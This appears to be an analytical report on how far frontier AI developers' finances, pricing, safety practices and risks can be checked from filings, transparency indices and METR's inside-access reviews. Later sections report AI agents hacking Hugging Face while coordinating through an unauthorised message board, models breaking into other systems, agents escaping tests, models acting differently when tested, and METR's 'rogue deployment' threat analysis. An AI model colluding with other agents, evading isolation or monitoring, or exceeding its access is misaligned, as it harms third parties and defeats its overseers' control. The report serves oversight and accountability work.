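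Sales through Amazon's and Google's clouds made up 47% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and Reuters estimated that the two companies kept about 16 cents of each dollar of those sales, or $351 million. Anthropic counts the whole dollar as revenue and the 16 cents as a marketing cost, arguing that it sets the price and provides the service. OpenAI told its investors and staff that this inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions. The effect was at most a few hundred million dollars in 2025, but OpenAI's claim is plausible for 2026. Cloud marketplaces supplied about 44% of Anthropic's $33.2 billion in revenue in the first nine months of that year, so if the fee stayed at 16%, the cloud companies kept about $2.3 billion, or 7% of the total. Both accounting methods give the same operating result, because leaving the fee out of revenue also means leaving it out of costs.

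### What an audited filing adds, and what it omits

A private company may have audited accounts too, as the leak from OpenAI shows, but it can choose which numbers to publish. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, written before the filing became public, said investors still lacked audited earnings, gross margin, cash flow and customer concentration. An S-1 has to cover bad quarters as well as good ones, and buyers of the shares can sue the company if the prospectus is misleading.

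This verification is real but limited. An outside auditor examines the annual accounts, but the figures for the third quarter of 2026 are unaudited. According to the cover of the S-1, the SEC has not judged whether the prospectus is accurate or adequate. Still, the filing settled questions that rumours had left open. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, cited press figures of $16.8 billion for third-quarter revenue and 11% for the adjusted operating margin, which excludes stock-based pay and some donations. Five days later, the amended filing gave $17.0 billion and 15%.

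The filing contains much less information about safety. Franzen lists first-half spending of $3.15 billion on personnel and $3.17 billion on sales, marketing and partnerships, in addition to computing costs. None of these figures shows the cost of safety testing separately, so a reader cannot tell whether Anthropic spends 1% or 20% of its research budget on it. Even if the company published that number, it would not show how well the testing works.

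The long passages on risk deal mostly with what might happen to shareholders. Anthropic warns that human reviewers may be unable to keep up with autonomous systems, and that some agreements with outside evaluators expose it to unlimited liability for certain claims. *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) highlights a warning that no single insurer may be able to cover an AI catastrophe. Victims would bear any damages beyond what a company and its insurance could pay.

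Mowshowitz, a blogger who read the filing closely, complained that it mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A company selling shares has a reason to play both down. It also has a legal reason to mention every danger it can think of, so a long risk section is weak evidence of candour. The November amendment added one specific warning, that Anthropic might soon meet its own threshold for AI-accelerated research.

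Some disclosures in the filing would not have appeared in a company's own publicity. Anthropic revealed that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, had demanded information in October about privacy, product safety and security, among other subjects. Franzen notes that the inquiry does not establish wrongdoing.

The reported figures contain even less information about quality control. A customer would want to know how often Anthropic serves a different version of a model, how often its filters block harmless requests, and how many billing complaints turn out to be right. None of this can be inferred from a gross margin of 85%, which would be much the same whether the company served every request as advertised or cut corners on a few. The filing does document that Anthropic was short of computing power and paying extra for it, which gave it a motive to cut corners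 but doesn't show that it did.

### The price of a token and the price of a task

Usage-based sales made up about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. These customers care about the effective price of a finished task, which is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens the task takes.

At $50 per million output tokens, a task that uses 40,000 tokens costs $2. If a new version of the model uses 60,000 tokens for the same task, the cost rises to $3, although the list price has not changed. If the company also lowers its price by a third, the customer pays $2 again, because the model uses 50% more tokens.

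More tokens can be worth paying for. Suppose the 40,000-token version succeeds half the time, and the customer can tell when it has failed and try again. Each success then costs $4 on average. If the 60,000-token version succeeds nine times in ten, each success costs about $3.33, which is cheaper even though each attempt costs more. A customer who cannot tell when an answer is wrong cannot work out the cost per success from the bill.

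Companies changed all the parts of this calculation during 2025 and 2026:

- **List prices.** In November 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 at $25 per million output tokens, down from $75 for Opus 4.1. A month later OpenAI priced GPT-5.2 at $14, up from $10 for GPT-5.1, and argued that the new model needed fewer tokens to reach the same quality.
- **Usage limits.** In August 2025 Anthropic added weekly limits to paid Claude subscriptions that already had limits resetting every five hours. The monthly fees stayed the same, so the heaviest users got less for their money.
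- **Tokenizers.** A tokenizer is the software that divides text into tokens. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it kept the $25 price but introduced a new tokenizer, and said that the same text could produce up to 35% more tokens, depending on its content.
- **Default effort.** With the same release, Anthropic raised the default effort level in Claude Code, its programming tool. Users who never touched the setting got more reasoning, and used more tokens.

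Anthropic disclosed the tokenizer change, but the resulting price rise would not appear on a price list. An answer that the old tokenizer counted as 40,000 tokens could count as up to 54,000 under the new one, raising its cost from $1.00 to as much as $1.35. Anthropic said that the net effect was favourable in its own coding tests, because the model needed fewer tokens to do the work. Customers can check the increase in token count by running the same text through both versions. The net effect varies from task to task, so the change could save a programmer money but raise costs for a lawyer.

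Tokenizers also make it hard to compare companies' prices. Two developers that both charge $25 per million tokens may divide the same page into different numbers of tokens, and their models may reason for very different lengths of time before writing it.

Subscribers can't calculate the price per task before buying if a company describes its usage limits only as "Base" or "Limited", as the maker of Grok does. If a $20 plan allows 200 tasks a month, a customer who uses all of them pays 10 cents per task. Halving the limit raises that to 20 cents.

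### Pricing power and competition

Pricing power is a company's ability to charge more without losing many customers. An 85% gross margin is weaker evidence of it than it seems. Training a model costs billions before the first sale, while each answer afterwards costs little to produce. Even under hard competition, a company has to charge far more than an answer costs to recover the cost of training. After all its expenses, Anthropic kept 8% of its revenue as operating profit in its best quarter and lost money in the next.

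Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900% in September, so existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year before. By Klein and Leffler's reasoning, growth from existing customers is more reassuring than growth from new ones. But the increase could partly reflect customers finding it hard to leave, or tasks using more tokens than they used to.

PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, argues that customers become locked in. It estimates that a lead on benchmarks halves in six to twelve months, whereas the cost of switching persists. Claude Code is built into companies' systems for testing and releasing software and for meeting regulations, and replacing the model would not undo that. PitchBook put its share of enterprise coding at 54%. This plausibly explains why customers might tolerate higher prices, but it is not a measure of how much more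 they pay.

The best evidence of competition is in Anthropic's accounts. Nolan reports that lower prices on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have been about $17.6 billion, so average prices fell by a little over 3% in three months. Nolan suggests that rivals' price cuts may be the reason. However, this is mostly a fall in the price per token. If the average task took more tokens, Anthropic would record the extra tokens as growth in usage, and the customer's cost per task could have risen while the measured price fell.

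Cheap open-weight models limit what any company can charge for easy work. In late 2025 DeepSeek charged 42 cents per million output tokens for V3.2, whose weights anyone could download, while Opus 4.5 cost about 60 times as much. Many buyers still chose the expensive model. They may have judged it better, or they may have been unable to switch or to tell which was better. The first explanation is quite likely for difficult programming, since people can test code. It is less convincing for work whose quality buyers cannot check, which is where the lemons argument applies.

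Large customers have begun to resist the cost of AI. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) described "sticker shock" among companies and cited a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consulting firm Bain, in which 40% reported cost savings from AI of less than 10%. Poor use of the technology could explain such small savings as easily as high prices could. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called concern over costs the fairest criticism of AI so far.

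Companies kept buying despite the complaints. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the quarter after that report, which is extremely fast but much slower than the 144% of the quarter before. Resistance to cost may explain some of the slowdown. Mowshowitz offers other reasons, including unpopular models, a strong rival from OpenAI and a possible seasonal dip.

The evidence suggests that frontier developers have some power over customers who have built their work around one model, but not enough to stop list prices from falling. None of these filings, surveys and analysts' notes isolates an effect of either secrecy or concentration on prices. The market has high margins, hidden reasoning and few sellers, but it also has expensive research, scarce chips and rapid improvement, and any of these last three could raise prices even if every company were open.

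To separate these causes, a researcher would need records of individual tasks showing the model version, the tokens billed, the discount, and whether the result was good enough to use. List prices would not be enough, because the largest customers don't pay them. The researcher would also need the cost of serving each model, which companies keep confidential.

Researchers could then study concentration by looking at how prices change when new competitors arrive. When an open-weight model becomes good enough for translation but not for advanced programming, only translation faces new competition, though prices for both might fall because chips are getting cheaper. If the cost per usable translation fell by 30% and the cost per usable program by 10%, the difference of 20 percentage points would be a rough estimate of the effect of competition, provided both costs had been falling at the same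 rate beforehand.

An experiment would be a better test for secrecy. A company could give a random half of its business customers a detailed, auditor-checked account of the reasoning behind each bill, and give the other half the usual total. If the informed customers then lowered their effort settings, negotiated larger discounts or moved to cheaper models without getting worse results, the difference between the two groups in what they paid per usable task would measure how much the missing information had cost the uninformed customers.

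## Scores of what companies publish

Financial records reveal little about safety testing, so outsiders have to rely mostly on documents that developers choose to publish, such as system cards, safety frameworks and usage policies. Several groups have used these documents to score companies. The Foundation Model Transparency Index counts what companies disclose, the AI Safety Index grades how responsibly they seem to behave, and researchers at the non-profit SaferAI have graded their written safety frameworks.

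### The Transparency Index

A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model that people can adapt to many uses. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of the index, scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions, or indicators, about their flagship models, with one point for each yes. Thirty-four indicators cover what went into the model, such as training data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and release, and 36 cover what happens once people use it.

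The researchers contacted 23 companies in spring 2025. Seven, including Google, OpenAI and Meta, prepared reports on their own models. For six others, including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, the researchers searched public documents themselves and had an AI agent do the same search. For each company, the agent found additional information on an average of 13 of the 100 indicators, so even specialists had trouble finding everything these companies had disclosed.

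Two researchers then independently scored each company. They agreed on 89% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. Companies had a week to respond with corrections or new information, and many then exchanged emails and held calls with the researchers. This process raised the average score by almost 10 points.

A score therefore depends partly on how much work a company puts into the exercise. Companies that prepared their own reports averaged 54, and the others averaged 25. Some of that gap probably reflects real differences in openness. On six indicators that depend on something already public, such as a change log, companies that prepared reports also averaged more, 4.6 points to 3.5, but the gap was proportionally much smaller.

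The mean score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. The large frontier developers scored in the middle, and xAI tied for last with the image-generation company Midjourney, at 14. The top three companies sell mainly to businesses, which often know what to ask and take on some of the risk when they build a model into a product. That fits the economic argument that sellers disclose more to informed buyers, although Amazon also sells its models mainly to businesses and scored only 39. IBM put the cost of one of its small models at $10 million, so it probably has less to lose by publishing its methods than a company that spends billions.

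#### Safety tests, mitigations and monitoring

The total is a poor guide to safety disclosure because every indicator counts equally. A company gets as much credit for disclosing how much water it used in training as for publishing the results of its risk tests. The table shows each company's points in three groups of indicators that relate more directly to safety practices.

| Company | Risks and safety tests (of 5) | Mitigations (of 5) | Monitoring after release (of 7) | Whole index (of 100) |
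|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 5 | 4 | 7 | 95 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 4 | 4 | 46 |
| Google | 1 | 2 | 3 | 41 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 4 | 5 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 1 | 0 | 32 |
| Meta | 1 | 0 | 2 | 31 |
| Alibaba | 0 | 0 | 0 | 26 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 |

OpenAI trails Google by six points on the whole index but has twice as many points in these three groups.

Companies publish much more about what their models can do than about the dangers. Twelve of the 13 published capability tests, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. Google did not get the point for this, possibly because results had to be published at release and its safety results for Gemini 2.5 Pro came weeks later. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies favor capability results because they help to sell a model, while risk results could help somebody sue.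 Only IBM published the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat its risk tests.

Mitigations are measures that reduce a risk, such as training a model to refuse certain requests. Eight companies listed their mitigations and five explained which risks each mitigation addressed, but only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evidence of how well theirs worked. No company published enough for outsiders to repeat the tests of its mitigations. Eight companies, including Anthropic and Google, described how they protect model weights from theft. Anthropic and Google both cite security as a reason for withholding other information, so they evidently think some disclosure about defences is safe.

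The monitoring indicators include rewards for people who find flaws, legal protection for good-faith researchers, and reports of security incidents and misuse. The average company earned three of the seven points. No company gave detailed figures for how much people used its flagship model, so outsiders can't calculate a rate of misuse even if a company reports that it caught 500 cases.

The index also covers some aspects of quality control. Every company publishes a change log, but Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI did not explain how they name, update and retire versions.

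### How much disclosure really fell

The headline average score fell 17 points from 58 in 2024. But the researchers changed which companies and indicators they included between editions, and for some companies they also changed who gathered the evidence.

Nine of the 14 companies scored in 2024 were scored again in 2025, and their average fell by only five or six points, from about 55 to 49. The rest of the fall in the overall average comes from replacing five companies that had averaged a little over 60 with four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) that averaged 21.5.

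Two of those nine, Anthropic and Mistral, prepared their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Excluding them, the average fell by less than two points, but some companies' scores changed much more. IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while Meta lost 29, OpenAI 14 and Google 6.

Changes to the questions are an even bigger obstacle to comparing the 2024 and 2025 scores. Of the 100 indicators, nine stayed the same, 36 were revised and 55 are new. Many became stricter. A company could once earn a point for a loose description of what its model could do, but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for. Others became easier. Companies now have to name only their five largest data sources, and they can get credit for explaining that a supplier holds the information they lack. Somebody would have to score the 2024 reports against the 2025 questions to tell how much of the change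 in scores came from harder questions and how much from greater secrecy.

The earlier improvement is also hard to interpret. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same 100 indicators as the 2023 edition, and the average score rose from 37 to 58. But in 2023 the researchers relied on public documents, whereas in 2024 they asked companies for reports, which often contained new information.

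Comparing individual disclosures avoids most of these problems. In 2024, OpenAI described how it enforced its usage rules, including its use of warnings, suspensions and bans. It disclosed much less about this in the system card for o3, the model scored in 2025. Meta stated how many chips it used to train Llama 2, but for Llama 4 it gave only the chip type and total hours of use, and it published no technical report. The rankings within each year are also informative. Of the six companies scored in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI were the most open in 2023 and the least open in 2025.

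Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own results page, reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports in 2025, down from 74% the year before. The combined evidence suggests that several frontier developers became less open, but it does not support a 17-point decline across the industry.

No newer edition had appeared by early December 2026, and Stanford's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, repeats the December 2025 average. The scores therefore describe models such as Claude 4, o3 and Grok 3, which their makers have since replaced.

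### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades companies on what they disclose and also, as far as outsiders can tell, on what they do. Staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June from public documents, news reports, safety benchmarks and a survey that five of the companies answered.

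Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F. They included Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and David Krueger, a founding research director of the UK's AI Security Institute. The 37 indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for keeping control of future systems), governance, and information sharing. Each expert graded only some domains and decided how to weight each indicator. The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the experts disagreed.

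Anthropic came first with a C+, or 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4. OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) each got a C. Meta got a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba each got a D–. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed.

The top three companies all got their best grades for information sharing, with a B+ for Anthropic and a B– for the other two. They did worst on existential safety, where none scored above a D+.

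In risk assessment, all three leaders got a C+. Reviewers praised the breadth of OpenAI's testing and Anthropic's tests for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. But they found that no company had run human uplift trials on the flagship models in the index. These trials compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model's help, so they are directly relevant to companies' claims about biological weapons. The reviewers also found almost no independent checks of the companies' safety tests, and noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay their outside testers.

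The reviewers' harshest comments on safety frameworks were about pledges to pause development if a model became too dangerous. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped such pledges, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. This finding is among the firmest in the index because anyone can compare the old and new policies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the changes as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

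#### Changes since December 2025

Fortune (2025) reported that xAI came fourth in the previous index, Z.ai fifth and Meta sixth. Six months later, Meta had risen to fourth and xAI had dropped to seventh. Reviewers credited Meta with a more detailed safety framework. They found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI and criticised it over reports that Grok had generated sexual images of children. For the first time since the index began, xAI did not answer the survey, so reviewers had less evidence that might have counted in its favour.

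OpenAI's fall from a C+ to a C matters much less, since the company missed the higher grade by 0.02. The institute kept 35 indicators and most of the panel, so its grades are easier to compare over time than Transparency Index scores. However, it added indicators on serious incidents and military use, both in the current-harms domain, where xAI got an F.

Some of the indicators used to grade companies measure policy positions, including their approach to AI legislation and whether they endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be made safe. Readers who reject that position have a reason to discount those parts of the grade, though these indicators are a small share of the evidence.

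### Marks for written safety frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses 12 companies on their safety frameworks alone, leaving out system cards, research papers and reported conduct. It marks each framework against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion range from 0% for a practice the framework never mentions to 100% for an exemplary commitment. The criteria form four equally weighted groups, covering how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them, and assigns responsibility for decisions.

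For example, one criterion is whether a company states the most risk it will accept, perhaps as a number of deaths from a biological attack. Every company scored below 25% on defining this limit, often because its framework used words such as "severe" without a way to measure them. Companies score higher for promising that they "will" do something than for saying they "may consider" it.

Anthropic scored 34% overall, OpenAI 33%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. The median was 18%, and the Canadian company Cohere came last with 8%. G42, from the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24%, but SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework.

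These marks are low partly because the researchers chose a standard that older industries took decades to reach. They also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the best commitment that any of the 12 had made on each criterion. Companies could therefore raise their scores considerably by copying promises that competitors have already made.

The researchers gave marks for having a commitment, so a company could get credit for a danger threshold that it had set far too high. Anthropic's 34% may also be out of date, because it is for a policy from May 2025 that the company replaced in February 2026. The AI Safety Index reviewers considered the newer policy and criticised its weaker pause commitment.

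### Why the rankings differ

Five frontier developers appear in all three assessments.

| Company | Transparency Index, 2025 | AI Safety Index, summer 2026 | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 2.66 | 34% |
| Google | 41 | 2.01 | 20% |
| OpenAI | 35 | 2.28 | 33% |
| Meta | 31 | 1.32 | 21% |
| xAI | 14 | 0.65 | 16% |

Anthropic comes first and xAI last in each column. This agreement is weaker evidence than three independent scores would be, because the three groups read many of the same documents. For the safety frameworks domain, the Future of Life Institute also used SaferAI's criteria and some of its evidence, though the institute's own reviewers chose the grades.

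Google's rank varies most among the five. It comes second on transparency, but it earned many of those points for disclosures that have little to do with safety. On safety frameworks it comes fourth, one percentage point behind Meta, and a few different judgements could reverse that order. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta describes specific ways in which a disaster could happen and makes firmer promises about monitoring, while Google DeepMind relies more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". The AI Safety Index also counts safety research, outside testing and the treatment of whistleblowers, so it puts Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta.

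xAI illustrates the difference between promises and conduct. Its framework scored close to the median of the 12 companies, well above Cohere's. But Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, a document similar to a system card, although its framework had promised to share test results.

### What the documents leave out

All three assessments depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose. Suppose one company publishes a test in which its safety filter missed 30% of dangerous requests, while another has a filter that misses 5% but publishes nothing. Only the first would get the Transparency Index point for disclosing how well its mitigations work. IBM earned this point by publishing its model's scores on seven types of harm, which ranged from 0.81 to 0.87 (higher is better), and it would have earned the same point if every score had been 0.3.

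That is reasonable for an index of transparency, but it is a bigger problem for assessments that people read as measures of safety. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice and has to assume official reports are true. Stelling and colleagues warn that their scores may underrate companies with strong but undocumented practices and overrate companies that break their promises. Reviewers with inside access could correct some of these errors.

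Internal deployment, a developer's use of its own models, is one of the largest gaps in what companies publish. Gioino (2026) reported in *'We can't trust them completely'* on a September briefing by Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at the think tank GovAI. Chan said that companies had not necessarily done much safety testing on the models they were using internally, and had sometimes not switched on internal safeguards. He added that the tests companies publish before a release may not represent how they have used the model.

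Chan was drawing partly on incidents in which AI agents escaped from tests, but did not say which of these were partly caused by missing safeguards. The firmest evidence comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which both acknowledged that their models were running without some of the usual safeguards when they broke into other companies' systems. Companies can have good reasons to remove safeguards for a test, since a model that refuses dangerous requests may not show what it can do. The companies' statements therefore don't show that staff use models without safeguards for everyday work, but outsiders have little evidence to rule this out.

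A system card could accurately describe tests of the finished product and earn full marks for risk evaluation even if engineers had spent the previous two months using an earlier version with its filters off. California now requires large developers' safety frameworks to cover internal use, but a framework describes policy and does not have to record what happened with a particular model.

The AI Safety Index survey covers internal deployment. Only OpenAI explained how its external testing related to internal use, and it disclosed that outsiders had finished testing only after a period of broad use inside the company. The index recommended that OpenAI assess the risks before broad internal use. It made no such recommendation to the other companies, which may have done the same without reporting it.

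## Reviews by outsiders given inside access

Companies have privately shown outsiders some of the evidence they leave out of published documents. During 2026 several frontier developers let METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, read confidential reports, interview staff and test models that the public could not use. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on its home page as past partners in pilot risk assessments, and says they have given it tokens and access to models. It uses these for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so it gets something valuable from the companies it reviews even when they pay no fee.

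METR's reviews concern severe dangers, such as AI systems escaping human control. They do not cover quality control, so a customer can't use them to check whether a company served the model it advertised.

### Two reviews of Anthropic's own arguments

A risk report is a developer's written argument about how much danger its models pose. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote one about sabotage, the possibility that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would work against the people using or supervising it. METR (2026) reviewed the argument using an unredacted copy of the report and other internal material. In its full review, METR says its copy included five passages missing from the public version.

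METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from such behaviour was "very low but not negligible". It disagreed mainly about the tests Anthropic had used to look for bad behaviour. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it, and METR thought this might have weakened the results. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there was more. It was confident partly because Opus 4.6 had been on public sale for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer judging a model before its release would not have that evidence.

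METR reviewed both the original report and Anthropic's revised version, which it received on 3 March. METR recommended reading its review of the original, which shows what it thought of the argument before Anthropic changed it.

METR (2026) was much more critical of the section on automated research in another Anthropic document, the February risk report. Anthropic argued there that Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. It relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and people are bad at judging this about their own work. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", an error that matters more in a small sample. It also considered only full automation and ignored the danger that partly automated research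 might already speed up progress a great deal.

METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion about the risk if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests and the lack of any public report of the model automating a key field supported it. Anthropic was therefore probably right about the risk, but the evidence it provided was not enough to show this.

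The public version of that section had no specific redactions for METR to comment on. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that the section relied substantially on evidence Anthropic had not published, including internal test suites and the survey itself. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out.

METR's summaries of these two reviews mention neither a fee nor the number of days its staff spent on them.

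### Four companies in one report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and shared confidential information about how staff used AI, how the company monitored it, and how quickly it was improving. Because METR assessed each company's use of AI as a whole, the report covered the internal deployment that system cards usually miss.

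METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It sorted its evidence into means (the harmful actions the agents were capable of), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the company's safeguards). METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that would be hard to shut down. It expected the risk to grow substantially within months.

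The terms gave METR more freedom than some earlier arrangements, under which companies had to approve its reports before publication. This time each company received a private report on itself and chose which confidential details METR could use, but none had a right to approve the public report. The companies got a draft a week before publication, and METR made small changes in response.

However, any company could leave silently before it approved those details. Suppose five companies had started, and one had left after METR found that its monitoring barely worked. The public report would have covered only the other four and made the industry look better than it was. Nothing in METR's account suggests that this happened, but under these terms readers would not have known if it had. The option to leave also gave the companies bargaining power, since METR could lose months of work by pushing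 too hard over one detail.

METR acknowledged this pressure, writing that it contested redactions only when it had a fairly strong reason, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and dropped some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions. It mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant, and some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. METR still stood by its conclusions. A reader commenting on the report said that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

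### Six days at OpenAI

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents hacked it over several days, and OpenAI let outsiders investigate. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August. They spent six days on site, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026).

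The reviewers found that roughly 700 agents had taken part. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they communicated through an unauthorised shared message board and coordinated to pursue goals that none of them could have achieved alone.

Hugging Face could study the break-in from its own side, but the agents' reasoning was in OpenAI's records. An outside account of that reasoning is therefore worth much more than a press release by the company whose agents did the damage. But the investigation was short. Three people working eight-hour days for six days would have had about 12 minutes for each agent, so they probably relied on samples or automated searches for much of it. They investigated what the agents did and why, not whether OpenAI's managers had any warning, which would require interviews and internal messages from before the hack.

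### How fast Anthropic's research is accelerating

By the time that investigation appeared, METR also had people at Anthropic. Between 12 August and 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the access was broad but incomplete, because METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

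The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

The estimate depends heavily on the method of analysis. Other reasonable choices gave METR figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. To explain that lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models are. METR settled on "around twice the rate" but said it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. The evidence that progress has sped up is therefore stronger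 than the evidence that its rate has doubled. The evidence also comes from well-specified tasks and may not apply to messier work.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, though it thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, but researchers at Anthropic told METR they saw "signs of life".

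METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That makes the finding a little more credible, since the reviewers were evidently not trying to confirm what they already believed.

#### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR wrote in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss. The missing material included key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks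 and forecasts.

This affects some findings much more than others. A reader can see how METR got from the benchmark scores to 1.9. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. That finding may matter more, but readers have to take it on trust because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

Mowshowitz suspects that the public argument is only the part METR was allowed to make, and that the full case is stronger. If he is right, the redactions made the acceleration look less certain than it was. But the full report might not settle the matter, because METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure what to make of it.

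Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the information could "accelerate other AI developers". This argument is stronger here than for most trade secrets, because if AI research is already speeding up dangerously, publishing details of Anthropic's methods could make things worse. But the same redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell which purpose a particular cut served.

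On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic to provide METR's unredacted report by 4 December or explain the cuts one by one (Faisal, 2026, *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*). Anthropic did neither, and its head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), replied in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the material was too commercially sensitive to share and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

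Byrne (2026) replied the same day in a letter also titled *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercial secrets, but asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne has the stronger argument in this exchange. White explains in the letter why the material should not become public, but says little about why a committee could not read it in confidence. Anthropic could argue that a committee of politicians would need technical advisers to make sense of the evidence, and that every extra reader adds a risk of leaks. Those concerns support using a secure reading room and a short list of readers, but only weakly support a flat refusal.

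### Below two in public, possibly above it in private

While METR was at Anthropic, it also compared two versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's article on that version, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code going into Anthropic's products and systems.

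The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also called it "plausible" that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

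The public statement was true of Anthropic's central estimate, which was below 2. But a reader of "not yet by a factor of 2" might well imagine 1.5, and would not guess that the company thought the factor might already be above 2. An index that scores disclosure would have given Anthropic credit for the statement, and only a reviewer with both versions could see that it left out this possibility.

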